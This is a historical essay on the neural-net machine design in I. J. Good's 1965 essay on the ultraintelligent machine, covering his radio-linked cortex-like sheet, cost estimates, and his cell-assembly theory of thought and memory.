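# The machine design in I. J. Good's 1965 essay on the first ultraintelligent machine

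## Good's 1965 essay and the ideas it starts from

In 1965 the British statistician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 58-page essay on how people might build a machine far more intelligent than themselves. The essay introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion", Good's name for the runaway improvement he expected once machines can design better machines. Later writers have often quoted the paragraph where he introduced it, but he spent most of the essay on how a very large artificial neural net could remember, recall and understand. Such a net consists of simple units joined by connections whose strengths change with experience, and Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain one.

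Later writers linked Good's name to a rather different design, seed AI. This is the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an initial AI that becomes more intelligent by understanding and rewriting its own source code. Critics now complain that the early theorists of AI risk expected the wrong kind of machine, and how much the two designs differ matters for that complaint.

### Who Good was

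Good (1916–2009) came to machine intelligence through codebreaking and probability. He earned his doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and joined Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, that May. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he worked there as the main statistician under Alan Turing, then under the chess champion Hugh Alexander and the mathematician Max Newman. He also contributed much of the theory for using Colossus, an early electronic computer built to attack a German teleprinter cipher.

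Turing's team scored each piece of evidence by how strongly it favoured one hypothesis over another, and added the scores as messages came in. Good called such a score a "weight of evidence", and he told the statistician David Banks that it had been an obsession of his ever since. In the same interview, Banks's *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996), he recalled discussing machine intelligence and automatic chess with Turing during the war. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) counts him among the founders of modern Bayesian inference, the branch of statistics that starts from an initial probability for a hypothesis and revises it as evidence arrives. Good often reasons this way in the essay, and in places it reads more like a paper on probability than on computers.

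After the war Good lectured at Manchester, where he had a small part in the university's computer project, and then spent eleven years in British signals intelligence. A few weeks of consulting for IBM in 1958–59 prompted his first long treatment of neural nets. MacTutor's *Irving John Good* lists his later posts. He was at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States from 1962 to 1964, when he drafted the essay, and held a fellowship at Oxford and the nearby Atlas Computer Laboratory when it appeared. In 1967 he moved to Virginia, where he stayed for the rest of his career.

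### The essay and its proportions

Good first presented the material in two talks, one in October 1962 at a Los Angeles conference on "biocommunications" and one in January 1963 at a meeting of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. The essay appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, a series of survey volumes. Sources differ on the publication year. dblp's *Advances in Computers, Volume 6* (1965) gives 1965, as does the copyright line in Virginia Tech's later reprint, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Another catalogue lists the same pages as Good (1966), *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*.

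Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The definition specifies only performance, so either a neural net or a conventional program could meet it. This is one reason people with very different machines in mind have been able to borrow it.

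The table of contents gives a fair idea of where Good's effort went.

| Section of the essay | Pages | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 31–32 | Aims and assumptions |
| 2. Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value | 33–36 | Definition, the explosion, cost, parallel hardware |
| 3. Communication as Regeneration | 37–39 | Recovering a clean signal from a noisy one |
| 4. Some Representations of "Meaning" | 40–42 | What a machine might store when it understands a sentence |
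| 5. Recall and Information Retrieval | 43–53 | Memory as a search under uncertainty |
| 6. Cell Assemblies and Subassemblies | 54–73 | How groups of neurons could carry thoughts |
| 7. An Assembly Theory of Meaning | 74–76 | Meaning in terms of those groups |
| 8. The Economy of Meaning | 77 | Why storing meanings saves space |
| 9. Conclusions | 78–79 | Good's opinions and forecasts |
| 10. Appendix | 80–82 | Mathematics of interacting clues |
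| 11. References | 83–88 | |

The famous paragraph on the intelligence explosion is in a section of about four pages that also covers the price of artificial neurons, a proposal for shuffling the pieces in chess, and the economic value of John Maynard Keynes. The section on cell assemblies is about twenty pages long, and together with the section on recall it makes up about 60 percent of the text before the references. These page counts are a better guide to what Good thought still needed working out than to what was important, since the explosion argument is short partly because it is simple.

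Good opened the essay by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote in the next sentence that to design one, people need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. He then offered a theory intended to "take more of the magic out of the brain". The theory modified an existing account of how neurons work in groups, chiefly by adding smaller groups that he called subassemblies.

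Good acknowledged that he could establish little of this. "No blueprint will be suggested", he warned, and he would not discuss transistors or diodes. He did not apologise for speculating, because he thought the early stages of any endeavour need the most speculation, and he described his conclusions as primarily his own opinions. He assumed a neural net partly "for definiteness", and hoped the theory would still contribute to psychology if the first ultraintelligent machine had no such net. Still, he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century.

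In the essay, Good called the neural net the "most likely" route. In a December 1993 interview with Banks, he remembered having thought neural networks "as likely as programming" to produce an intelligent machine, which is a weaker claim. The essay is better evidence of what he believed in the early 1960s, since the interview took place thirty years later. But the weaker claim still deserves some weight, because Good never treated nets and programs as rivals of which only one could succeed.

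### The 1959 lecture

Good said in that interview that the essay was provoked by a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb and by the perceptron, a learning machine devised by Frank Rosenblatt. IBM had asked him to evaluate the perceptron, and he had already discussed both in a lecture at the company's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958. IBM issued the text the following June. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) outlines much of the later essay, including groups of neurons as the carriers of concepts, the advantage of having many units work at once, and the pairing of a network with an ordinary computer. It also uses the word "explosion" for what happens when a good enough machine works on designing a better one.

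Good began the lecture by distinguishing two ways of designing an intelligent machine. A designer can try to imitate the physiology of the brain, or can analyse particular activities that people call intelligent and reproduce the behaviour on any suitable machine, usually by programming a general-purpose computer. Most researchers at the time took the second approach. Good mentioned programs that played checkers and chess or proved theorems in logic and geometry.

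Good thought that "it may be possible to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it". This was his answer to the objection that nobody can hope to copy intelligence without knowing accurately what it is. A programmer has to know how a task is done before writing the program, but someone who copies a structure might get the ability with it and understand it only later, if at all.

Good listed fifteen properties of the brain and its owner that a designer might or might not need to copy. Some were predictable, such as the vast number of neurons and the large amount of parallel working. He also included odder ones, such as the capacity for pain and pleasure, the variety of effects that drugs have, and the fact that people can be psychoanalysed. He did not claim to know which of the fifteen a designer could safely leave out.

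Good supported both approaches, backing work on chess, geometry and the reading of handwriting as well as work on nets. He guessed that efficient intelligent machines would eventually combine a general-purpose computer with partly random networks. The computer would handle the parts of thinking that people had completely analysed, and the networks would handle the rest. He compared this division to the one between the conscious and unconscious mind.

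### Neurons, cell assemblies and the perceptron

Good's design uses a few ideas from the brain science of the 1940s and 1950s. A neuron, or nerve cell, has a cell body with branching fibres called dendrites, which mostly receive signals, and an axon, which carries signals to other neurons. The axon of one neuron meets a dendrite of another at a junction called a synapse. An incoming signal makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire at some synapses (excitation) and less likely at others (inhibition).

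In Good's simplified model, a neuron that receives *x* excitatory signals and *y* inhibitory signals within a short interval fires if *x* − *y* is at least as large as some threshold θ, and otherwise stays silent. With a threshold of 3, five excitatory signals and two inhibitory ones are just enough to make it fire, but a third inhibitory signal would prevent it. Firing is all-or-none, so a neuron well over its threshold sends the same pulse as one barely over it. After firing, a neuron cannot fire again for about a thousandth of a second.

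Single neurons of this sort are too simple to stand for a thought. Hebb proposed that the brain uses cell assemblies, large groups of neurons that fire together as a unit, each group standing for one thought or word. The same neuron can belong to many assemblies. The strength of the synapses among its members holds an assembly together, and learning consists of changes in those strengths. Hebb's student Peter Milner later gave inhibition a larger role. In his version, most synapses within an assembly are excitatory and most of those between assemblies are inhibitory, so the assemblies compete. The opposite extreme is the idea that each concept has its own neuron. Good thought this very unlikely, because cutting a single neuron would then often have a large effect on behaviour, whereas surgeons could sometimes remove part of a person's cortex, the brain's outer layer, with little noticeable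 result.

The perceptron was an attempt to build a learning system from artificial units of this general kind. In the simple form Good described, a mosaic of sensory points, each on or off, serves as the retina. Random connections, some excitatory and some inhibitory, run from these points to a layer of association units. Each association unit feeds one of two response units, which represent two possible answers, such as "square" and "circle". Each association unit has an adjustable value *v*. When *x* of its excitatory inputs and *y* of its inhibitory inputs are active, its output is (*x* − *y*)*v*, so a unit with a high value has more influence on the answer.

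The perceptron is trained by reinforcement, which here means raising *v*. The term comes from psychology, where it means reward or punishment that makes the preceding behaviour more or less likely. The experimenter shows the machine a shape and chooses which response unit will send reinforcement back to the association units that feed it, to make the wanted answer more likely next time. Nobody writes down what a square is, because Rosenblatt wanted a machine to sort stimuli into classes without precise programming, and even without its designer understanding what the classes were.

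Good liked the aim of Rosenblatt's perceptron better than its results. Rosenblatt had apparently withdrawn all his theorems, and nobody had properly reported the experiments. A perceptron was rumoured to tell squares from circles. Good suspected that if it could, this was because each new square covered much the same area as some square it had seen before. He listed the choice of a good name first among Rosenblatt's contributions. So when he put a vast neural net at the centre of his own essay a few years later, he based his case mostly on the brain rather than on a machine that already worked.

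In the lecture, Good defined learning as the modification of a procedure, in the light of experience, in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modification is itself a procedure, which he called type II. A system that improves this method is doing type II learning, and higher types are defined in the same way. He conjectured that successive layers of the cortex correspond to successively higher types. He also suggested that a machine able to detect an improvement in its own way of classifying experience could reward itself, and so improve without a teacher. This matters for the comparison with seed AI because the machine improves itself at more than one level, but entirely through reinforcement inside the network. Good's account doesn't require it to read or rewrite a description of itself.

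## The hardware: a parallel neural net joined to a computer

Good named the main parts of the machine but offered no blueprint. The largest part is an artificial neural net, which he expected to be "ultraparallel", his word for a machine in which very many units work at once. An ordinary electronic computer would work closely with the net and handle the "more formalizable" operations, those that can be reduced to explicit rules. The machine would also have a large but fairly slow store of information, and senses and limbs to make it easier to teach.

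### The parts around the net

Good estimated that the computer and the store would cost millions of dollars. He wrote that the machine "might as well" have them, since they would add little to the cost of the net.

Good had at least one job in mind for the computer. When someone tries to recall a word or a fact from several clues, the clues often overlap, and a proper estimate of the probabilities has to correct for the overlap. The full correction is a long series of terms. Good thought the human brain might manage only the first few, and that an ultraintelligent machine could use more by having its computer do the arithmetic.

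The slow store follows ordinary computing practice. Most computers of the time already had several levels of storage, each larger and slower than the one before, because a very large store with instant recall would have cost too much. Good also suggested that the machine could record all its experiences on photographic film, along with accurate times. It would then have perfect recall as well as the fallible, brain-like memory in its net, which he thought would give it an advantage over most people.

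Good proposed senses and limbs for the machine mainly to help its teacher. A human would do much of its early teaching, so he wanted inputs and outputs that a person could grasp intuitively. The input might include a field of vision and a field of touch, and the output might control artificial limbs. This would make the machine "something of a robot", and he expected a robot to be easier to teach because its activity is concrete.

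### The 1959 version

Good had already described a general-purpose computer joined to a network in his 1959 lecture, where he called such networks "locally random or partially random". The designer of such a network sets the broad layout but leaves the connections between nearby units to chance. He thought the brain was probably like this at birth. Even identical twins have different fingerprints, and the cortex is far more complicated than a fingerprint, so genes could hardly fix every local connection.

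Good also had engineering reasons for randomness. A large enough random network will contain every smaller network the machine could need. A designer could get the same result by connecting every unit to every other, but a random network offers more variety for the same spending on connections. Good added that randomness might solve some design problems "by simply evading them". If a manufacturer wanted every machine to start out identical, it could use a pseudo-random pattern, which looks random but comes from a fixed rule.

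Good matched the computer to the conscious mind and the networks to the unconscious because logic is a conscious process and recognition mostly isn't. A person can set out the steps of logical reasoning for a programmer to copy, but people can recognise a face that they could not draw. He thought the difficulty in designing automata lay in "expressing in conscious terms what is unconscious", and a network that learned to recognise things would spare the designer some of that work.

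Good changed this comparison in the 1965 essay. He suggested that a conscious thought corresponds to an active cell assembly, and unconscious thoughts to the smaller subassemblies. Both kinds of thought would therefore take place inside the net, and the computer would be more like a calculator for it.

The essay also describes partnerships between people and computers, in which the person has the role that the neural net would have in the ultraintelligent machine. The person contributes imagination, and the computer does routine calculations quickly and accurately. Good expected such partnerships to produce the best intellectual work until someone built an ultraintelligent machine. Max Newman, his wartime colleague, had told him in 1946 that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper", and Good thought a chess player could already do so quite effectively.

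### Why the net had to be parallel

Good expected large computers to run at a billion pulses per second by 1980. He estimated that they would probably be about a million times faster than the brain. This is roughly the ratio of a billion pulses per second to the maximum firing rate of a neuron that needs a thousandth of a second to recover after firing. In the 1959 lecture, Good had cited a similar figure as a reason for optimism, because it could help offset the huge number of neurons in the cortex. In the essay, he concluded that even this advantage would probably not be enough.

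He called this a "quantitative argument", but he gave the quantities without working through the calculation. Here is a reconstruction from his figures. The cortex has about five billion neurons, which can all work at once, while a serial machine does one operation at a time. If the machine is a million times faster than a neuron, and simulating each neuron takes only one operation, it can simulate a million neurons in real time. Five billion divided by a million is 5,000, so the machine would be 5,000 times too slow to simulate the whole cortex.

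Counting one operation per neuron greatly understates the serial machine's work, since a neuron combines signals from many synapses. Good put the number of synapses in the thousands per neuron, and mentioned that P. Mueller had estimated 300,000 at a recent meeting. If each synapse takes one operation, the reconstructed shortfall is much larger.

| Operations per neuron | How many times too slow | Time to simulate one second of the cortex |
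|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | About 83 minutes |
| 1,000 | 5 million | About 58 days |
| 300,000 | 1.5 billion | About 48 years |

These figures assume that the serial machine must update every neuron at every step, which may be too strict. Elsewhere in the essay, Good guessed that the representation of a single word occupies about a thirtieth of the cortex. If the machine could skip all the other neurons, the shortfall in the first row would drop from 5,000 to about 170. With a thousand synapses per neuron, it would still be about 170,000. So the case for parallel hardware depends more on the number of synapses than on the number of neurons, at least if the goal is to imitate the brain unit by unit.

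Good's second reason concerned memory. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer of the early 1960s could already store that many without much difficulty. Finding the right one quickly was much harder. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, and each pair may have its own strength of association. A conventional machine could keep a list of associated words for every word, but to recall anything it would have to slowly compare the lists for all the words it had recently received.

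Good admitted that a conventional computer with special equipment for comparing lists might do well at finding documents from index terms. But a neural net seemed to him "intuitively" more promising for ordinary language, where words depend heavily on one another. This argument is weaker than the one from speed, because it rests on a judgement about flexibility that he couldn't yet test. He guessed that only a machine with millions of units working in parallel could compete with the brain at recall. That is far fewer than the cortex's five billion neurons, so he apparently wasn't insisting on a full-sized copy.

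Good was not certain that the machine would need parallel hardware. Neurons are unreliable, and some die during a person's lifetime, yet the brain works very well. He inferred that it must rely partly on redundancy, doing more work than the task requires so that individual failures do little harm. A computer made of reliable parts could skip the extra work. The brain's total number of operations per second might then be a poor guide to what a machine needs, and he thought it "just possible" that a conventional design would be enough.

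On the reconstructed figures, at least 4,999 of every 5,000 neural operations would have to be redundant, meaning unnecessary in a reliable machine, even before counting synapses. That is a demanding condition but not an absurd one, since nobody knew how much of the brain's activity was needed for thought. Good answered his own doubt by pointing out that only a small proportion of a conventional computer's components are active at any moment, which he thought "a great waste". This is a reason to prefer parallel hardware even if a serial machine would work.

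### Connections by radio

A net of five billion neurons with a thousand synapses each would need five trillion connections. Good suggested that the machine might make them by radio, which is the most specific engineering proposal in the essay.

Many of the artificial neurons would contain a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Their range would be very short compared with the size of the whole machine, so each neuron would reach only its neighbours. Two neighbouring neurons would be connected if the transmitter of one and the receiver of the other were tuned to the same or nearly the same frequency, and more accurate tuning would make the connection stronger. Since a neuron has to receive signals from many others, its receiver would need many filters, each picking out a different frequency.

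Learning would then consist of changes in tuning, and Good described positive reinforcement as improved tuning of the filters. Suppose that one neuron transmits at a certain frequency and a neighbour's filter is set slightly to one side of it, so the neighbour picks up the signal only weakly. If the machine then does something that its teacher rewards, the filter moves closer to the right frequency, and the next pulse from the first neuron has more effect.

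The scheme is attractive because it replaces trillions of wires with settings that the machine can adjust as it learns. But Good gave it only a paragraph and left several problems open. He did not say what would move the filters or how a radio signal would inhibit a neuron instead of exciting it. Short-range transmitters also cannot link distant parts of the net directly. Later in the essay, he proposed that the strength of a synapse should move between a limited number of fixed levels, so the filters would presumably have to move in steps, although tuning can vary smoothly.

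Good wrote that the machine might "perhaps" use radio, so his design did not depend on it. He was also open to quite different materials. He noted that cryogenic components, which work at very low temperatures, had the advantage of using little power, and he thought that people might conceivably build small early versions with DNA.

### A sheet of five billion neurons

Good also suspected that the net should be thin and flat like the human cortex, which would measure about 50 cm by 50 cm if flattened out and is only 2 mm thick. His theory requires one net to hold a vast number of different cell assemblies, and he thought this might become impossible if the cortex were much thicker. He had no mathematical proof, so he suggested experimenting with an artificial net about 50 neurons thick and 10,000 neurons along each side.

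Multiplying the three dimensions gives five billion neurons, which is Good's figure for the cortex. The thickness is close to an estimate in his 1959 lecture, where he divided the volume of the cortex by its number of neurons and found that the space per neuron is roughly a cube a twentieth of a millimetre across. Taking the average thickness as 2.7 mm, he got a cortex about 54 neurons deep. At the same spacing, a 50 cm side would hold 10,000 neurons.

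Input from the senses and output to the limbs might connect to parts of the sheet's two surfaces so that neighbouring points stay neighbours. For example, adjacent points on an artificial retina would lead to adjacent points on the sheet. Good also proposed shaping the whole net like an umbrella, apparently so that the sheet could connect to a central control beneath it.

Good's evidence that thinness is useful was slight. He argued that there must be some advantage in a thin cortex, "otherwise people would have thicker ones". He was assuming that evolution leaves few useless features behind. But a feature can be useful to a living brain for reasons unrelated to thought, such as blood supply. Good recognised that a designer has to guess which features of the brain matter for its operation and which have "merely biochemical functions". He expected people to try smaller nets before a full-sized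 sheet, and he wanted more theory because without it the amount of experimenting might be prohibitive.

### What it would cost

Good wrote that with a hundred billion dollars it might be possible to simulate all the neurons of a brain at ten dollars each. That would pay for ten billion neurons, which is enough for two of his experimental sheets and matches the count for the whole brain in the 1959 lecture. He added that the money might cover "a whole man", which is harder to reconcile with the lecture. There he put the whole nervous system at about 100 billion neurons, which would cost a trillion dollars at the same price.

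Good gave no source for his price of ten dollars per neuron. That is low for a neuron with its connections, without which it is of little use. If each neuron has a thousand synapses and the price includes them, a synapse can cost no more than a cent.

To judge whether an ultraintelligent machine would be worth its cost, Good invented a partly joking unit of value, the "keynes". The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good made this amount one keynes. He suggested that the machine might be worth a megakeynes, or a million keynes, since it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. At the exchange rate then, $2.80 to the pound, his hundred-billion-dollar brain would cost a little over a third of a keynes.

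On those numbers, the machine's expected value far exceeds its cost, even if the project has only a small chance of success. Good knew that the weak point was his estimate of the machine's value. He said that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do more harm than good, and he mentioned that the human race might become redundant. If the value were large and negative, the same calculation would be a reason not to build the machine.

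Good doubted that anyone would provide more than a millikeynes of funding, and thought even this might be hard to obtain "without first building the machine". A millikeynes, a thousandth of a keynes, was £100 million, or about $280 million. At ten dollars each, that would buy 28 million artificial neurons, about one for every 180 in the human cortex.

The net would have to be much cheaper or much smaller, and Good allowed for both. He expected great advances in miniaturization by 1980, and he believed that ingenious design could make up for a shortage of money and components. He also hoped that by then the achievements of people working closely with computers would encourage larger grants.

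## Cell assemblies and subassemblies: how the network would think

Good's network, a sheet of five billion artificial neurons, needs a way to hold a thought and then move on to a suitable next one. To explain how it would hold a thought, Good used Hebb's idea that an active cell assembly represents one thought or word. He added the subassembly, a smaller and more tightly connected group of neurons within an assembly, which stays active after the assembly stops. He used subassemblies to explain how one thought leads to another.

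### Why a word needs many neurons

The simplest design would give every word its own artificial neuron. Good had already rejected this as an account of the brain, and in the essay he added engineering objections. To let the machine quickly associate any word with any other, the designer would have to build in a fibre in each direction for every pair of words. A vocabulary of 30,000 words would need about 900 million fibres, which Good thought very expensive. Without them, the machine would take too long to set up its associations. He also couldn't see how more than a small fraction of such a machine could be working at any one time.

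The argument from expense is weaker than it looks, because the full-sized net would have about five trillion connections, more than 5,000 times as many as the design Good was rejecting. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the net would also hold far more than associations between pairs of words. The argument from idle neurons is better, and Good developed it with an analogy from libraries.

Some libraries of the time recorded the subjects of a document as holes in a card. If each subject has its own position, a card with 300 positions can cover only 300 subjects. Superimposed coding avoids this limit by giving each subject a random set of positions. These sets may overlap. To index a document under several subjects, the librarian punches all their positions on one card. To find documents on a subject, the librarian pulls out every card with holes at all of that subject's positions. A few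 wrong cards will also come out by chance.

Suppose the card has *N* positions, each term uses *v* of them, and each document has *m* terms. One term leaves a given position unpunched with probability 1 − *v*/*N*, so all *m* terms leave it unpunched with probability (1 − *v*/*N*)^*m*. Good set this equal to one half, because having half the holes punched allows the greatest variety of patterns. Solving for *v* gives

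*v* = (1 − 2^(−1/*m*)) *N*.

When *m* is 20, *v* is about 0.034*N*, or one position in 29. On a card with 300 positions, each term would use about ten. A card that does not carry a given term has holes at all ten of that term's positions with a probability of about (1/2)^10, or one in a thousand. Such false matches are much rarer on a larger card.

Good then replaced the positions with neurons and the index terms with words. He took *m* = 20 from Twenty Questions, in which a player has up to twenty yes-or-no questions to identify something. Since the game is reasonably fair, he supposed that about twenty clues are enough to pick out a concept. Each word would occupy about a thirtieth of the cortex, or some 170 million neurons. Each neuron would help to represent about a thirtieth of the vocabulary, or roughly 1,000 words, none of which would depend on it.

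Good warned that the thirtieth was "not much better than a guess". If *m* were 10, a word would occupy about a fifteenth of the cortex, and if *m* were 40, about a fifty-eighth. The analogy is also loose. Half the positions on a well-used card are punched, but in a later calculation Good supposed that only a fifteenth of the cortex is active at once. He recognised that a brain, unlike a card, changes constantly, and thought the analogy would be a little better with a threshold at each position. Still, it shows how a system can store many items in the same units without confusing them, even when each item's units are chosen at random.

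The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield found that electrically stimulating a small area of cortex could stop a patient from recalling part of his vocabulary, which seems hard to square with a theory that spreads each word so widely. Good answered that stimulating special points might inhibit, or perhaps even set off, a large network of neurons. He may be right, but his answer makes his estimate hard to test, since local stimulation could then have either a small effect or a large one.

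### One thought every half second

Good defined a cell assembly as a great number of neurons that can all be active at least once within the same quarter to half second. A neuron fires in about a thousandth of a second, so signals have to travel around closed loops for the activity to last that long. Hebb got the idea of such loops from the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó. *The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó* explains that the loops gave Hebb a way to explain how the brain could retain a stimulus after it ended. In his lecture, Good had suggested that a signal might go around a loop 100 or 200 times during a single thought.

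Hebb had trouble naming these groups. According to *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, he first called one a "cage" and then a "lattice", until a colleague persuaded him in 1948 that "lattice" had too many wrong implications. Another colleague proposed "neuromorphon". Hebb settled on "cell-assembly", which he admitted sounded peculiar at first.

In Good's theory, a cycle begins when an assembly becomes active, perhaps because someone has just heard the word "milk". While signals circulate in this assembly, it inhibits the rest of the cortex enough to keep any other assembly from becoming very active. This is why a person has roughly one conscious thought at a time. After about half a second the assembly tires and breaks up, but some of its subassemblies continue, typically for about ten seconds, though they can last from one second to several minutes. Some may then break up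 into smaller, more tightly connected groups, which last even longer.

For a moment no assembly dominates the cortex. The central control then stimulates the cortex, and the surviving subassemblies become more active. When total activity reaches a critical level, the active neurons begin to inhibit most of the others, and Good took this as the moment a new assembly starts to fire. Which assembly fires depends on the latest input from the senses, the assembly that has just stopped, the subassemblies still active, and the lasting pattern of synaptic strengths. For example, "milk" might lead to "cow" in one conversation and "tea" in another, because earlier words have left different subassemblies active.

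Sometimes neurons that have never formed an assembly reach the critical level together. Their joint activity strengthens the connections among their subassemblies, and the cortex acquires a new assembly. Good thought this happens whenever a person learns something new or creates a concept. He guessed that consciousness is probably strongest while assemblies are growing, and that it may get used to assemblies that occur very often.

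A well-established assembly can start from a small fraction of its subassemblies. Good used this to explain why people can learn to read fast, since a practised reader need not look at all the print. At half a second per assembly, a ten-second sentence takes about twenty assemblies. He considered an attention span of about twenty assemblies essential for intelligence, although a machine's assemblies would not have to last half a second each. A somewhat longer span might improve on the brain, but beyond some point the concepts would become too complex for the network to relate to one another.

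Good expected subassemblies to exist because the connections within an assembly are unlikely to be equally dense everywhere, and a densely connected clump should keep exciting itself after the rest of the assembly has stopped. Good answered the objection that such a clump should also tire sooner by saying that its synapses would tend to be stronger. This answer does not really settle the matter, because stronger synapses would presumably make the neurons fire more and so tire faster, and the outcome depends on fatigue rates that Good did not have.

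He also compared an assembly to the gel that can form when small molecules link into long chains. Chemists often treat the gel as a single molecule of infinite size, but fairly large separate molecules can exist alongside it, as subassemblies might alongside an assembly. The comparison makes groups of intermediate size plausible. It doesn't show how long they would stay active, and Good admitted that a polymer is much less dynamic than a brain.

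Good used subassemblies to answer an objection from the psychologist Floyd Allport. Allport argued that if the assembly for a whole object is built from the assemblies for its parts, people should be able to perceive the whole and the parts equally vividly at the same time, and they do not. Good answered that the assembly for the whole contains only pieces of the assemblies for the parts, along with neurons that belong to none of them. The assembly for the whole can therefore fire without any of the assemblies for the parts firing completely.

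Good placed subassemblies in a scheme with five levels of memory, which he described as conjectural.

| Kind of memory | Duration | What carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate recall | About half a second | The active assembly |
| Very short-term | Half a second to 10 seconds, perhaps several minutes | Subassemblies that are still active |
| Short-term | 10 seconds or 10 minutes to about a day | "Primed" neurons, which have not fired but have become easier to fire |
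| Medium-term | About a day to a month, or to a week in people over 50 | Synaptic strengths, with little loss |
| Long-term | About a month to a hundred years | Synaptic strengths, with more loss of detail |

Only the top two levels need continuing activity. How the strengths in the bottom two change with use belongs to Good's account of learning.

### Reciting pi

Good's most detailed example is the ability of the mathematician A. C. Aitken and the songwriter Tom Lehrer to recite several hundred digits of pi. Suppose each man had one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9. The digit just spoken could not be enough to select the next one, because in the opening digits of pi, 3.14159265358979323846264, 6 is followed first by 5, then by 2, and then by 4. Even the last two digits would not be enough, since 26 is followed once by 5 and once by 4.

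Good supposed that the reciter uses the previous six digits. If no sequence of six occurs twice in the first 500 digits, any six consecutive digits determine the next. For example, 415926 is always followed by 5. Good did not confirm that the condition holds, but it is a reasonable assumption. Among 500 random digits, the chance that no sequence of six repeats is nearly 90 percent, whereas at least one sequence of five will probably repeat.

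The order of the six digits is hard to remember when each digit has only one assembly. Good's solution was to give the subassemblies different lifetimes. Suppose, for illustration, that each digit leaves six subassemblies active and that one of them dies out each time the reciter says another digit. Immediately after 415926, these subassemblies would remain active:

| Digit | Digits spoken since | Subassemblies still active |
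|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |

The number of surviving subassemblies shows how long ago the reciter said each digit. Together, these 21 subassemblies activate the assembly for 5. If the reciter had said 145926 instead, the digit 1 would have one surviving subassembly and the digit 4 would have two, and this combination could lead to a different digit. Good needed each digit to lose at least one subassembly at every step for the first six steps, but he did not need exactly six per digit.

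The example is favourable because the digits in 415926 all differ. If a digit occurs twice, its assembly fires twice, and the second firing would presumably restore all its subassemblies and erase the record of the first. About 85 percent of random six-digit sequences contain a repeated digit. A reciter could recover some of the lost information from digits further back, since a ten-second trace would cover twenty digits at two digits per second. Good also thought there was a strong possibility that a calculating prodigy has a separate assembly for each of the hundred pairs of digits, which would make repeats less common.

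The example suggested an experiment to Good. If Aitken recited more slowly, more of the subassemblies would die out between digits. He would still have enough clues at a moderately slower pace, but at some point they should run out. The slowest pace at which he could still recite would then provide evidence about how many subassemblies each digit has and how long they last. An experimenter would have to stop him from silently repeating the digits, and a distraction strong enough to do that might also disturb the subassemblies.

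The theory also explains why it is hard to recite a sequence backwards. A run of thoughts leaves behind subassemblies that were active when the next thought occurred, so they tend to bring that thought back. They have no similar connection with what came before the run.

### Sleep and dreams

Good linked subassemblies especially with preconscious thoughts, which lie just outside awareness. A subassembly can influence what a person thinks next without being a conscious thought itself.

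Good used the same idea to explain what happens as people fall asleep. A drowsy person may have short periods with no active assembly. The last assembly then has time to recover from its fatigue, and its subassemblies can start it again. This would explain why sleepy thoughts sometimes go around in circles. During dreams, the cortex may not have enough energy to support many complete assemblies. The subassemblies would then be much less inhibited than usual, and far more of them might be active, in less logical combinations.

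Good thought this could explain the speed of dream images and the sudden changes of subject. The weakness of the activity could also explain why people forget their dreams so easily on waking. These explanations are neat but provide little evidence for the theory, because Good already knew what dreams were like and was free to choose how the subassemblies behaved.

Good conjectured that the purpose of sleep might be to replay and consolidate the sequences of assemblies that had been of greatest interest during the day. While a person is awake, active assemblies keep inhibiting half-formed subassemblies, which would have time to organise themselves during sleep. He thought an ultraintelligent machine might also benefit from periods of comparative rest, "but not by being switched off".

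### How to stop one assembly from filling the cortex

All of this depends on keeping activity within bounds, which Hebb's original theory could not do because it let neurons excite one another but left out inhibition. Milner (1957), in *The Cell Assembly*, compared the resulting network to a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction stays steady if, on average, one neutron from each split causes another split. In the same way, activity in Hebb's network stays steady if each firing neuron makes, on average, one other neuron fire.

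The reactor is stable because each neutron causes slightly fewer splits when the number of neutrons rises. But in Hebb's network, each active neuron makes more others fire as activity rises, because a neuron is more likely to fire when several signals reach it at once. A small increase in activity therefore grows until every neuron is firing as fast as it can, and a small decrease grows until they all stop. Milner concluded that the network has only two stable states, "full on" and "full off". Neither could represent a particular thought. Learning worsens the instability by strengthening the connections through which activity spreads.

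Milner attributed Hebb's omission of inhibition to the physiology of the time. Many physiologists had resisted the idea because it did not fit well with the electrical theory of how signals cross a synapse. That may be only part of the explanation. *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* notes that Hebb's former supervisor, Karl Lashley, included inhibition in his own diagrams of neural networks. Lashley had read a draft of Hebb's book but was not persuaded by it.

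Milner's remedy was to add small inhibitory cells throughout the cortex. When a large neuron fires, it sends signals to distant neurons and also excites the inhibitory cells nearby, which stop its neighbours from firing. Suppose one neuron could make ten others fire if nothing inhibited them. At first, activity grows from one neuron to ten and then to a hundred. As firing becomes denser, more and more signals arrive at neurons that are already inhibited. Growth stops when only a tenth of the signals succeed, since each neuron then causes one other to fire. Inhibition keeps activity near this level, because it strengthens when activity rises and weakens when activity falls.

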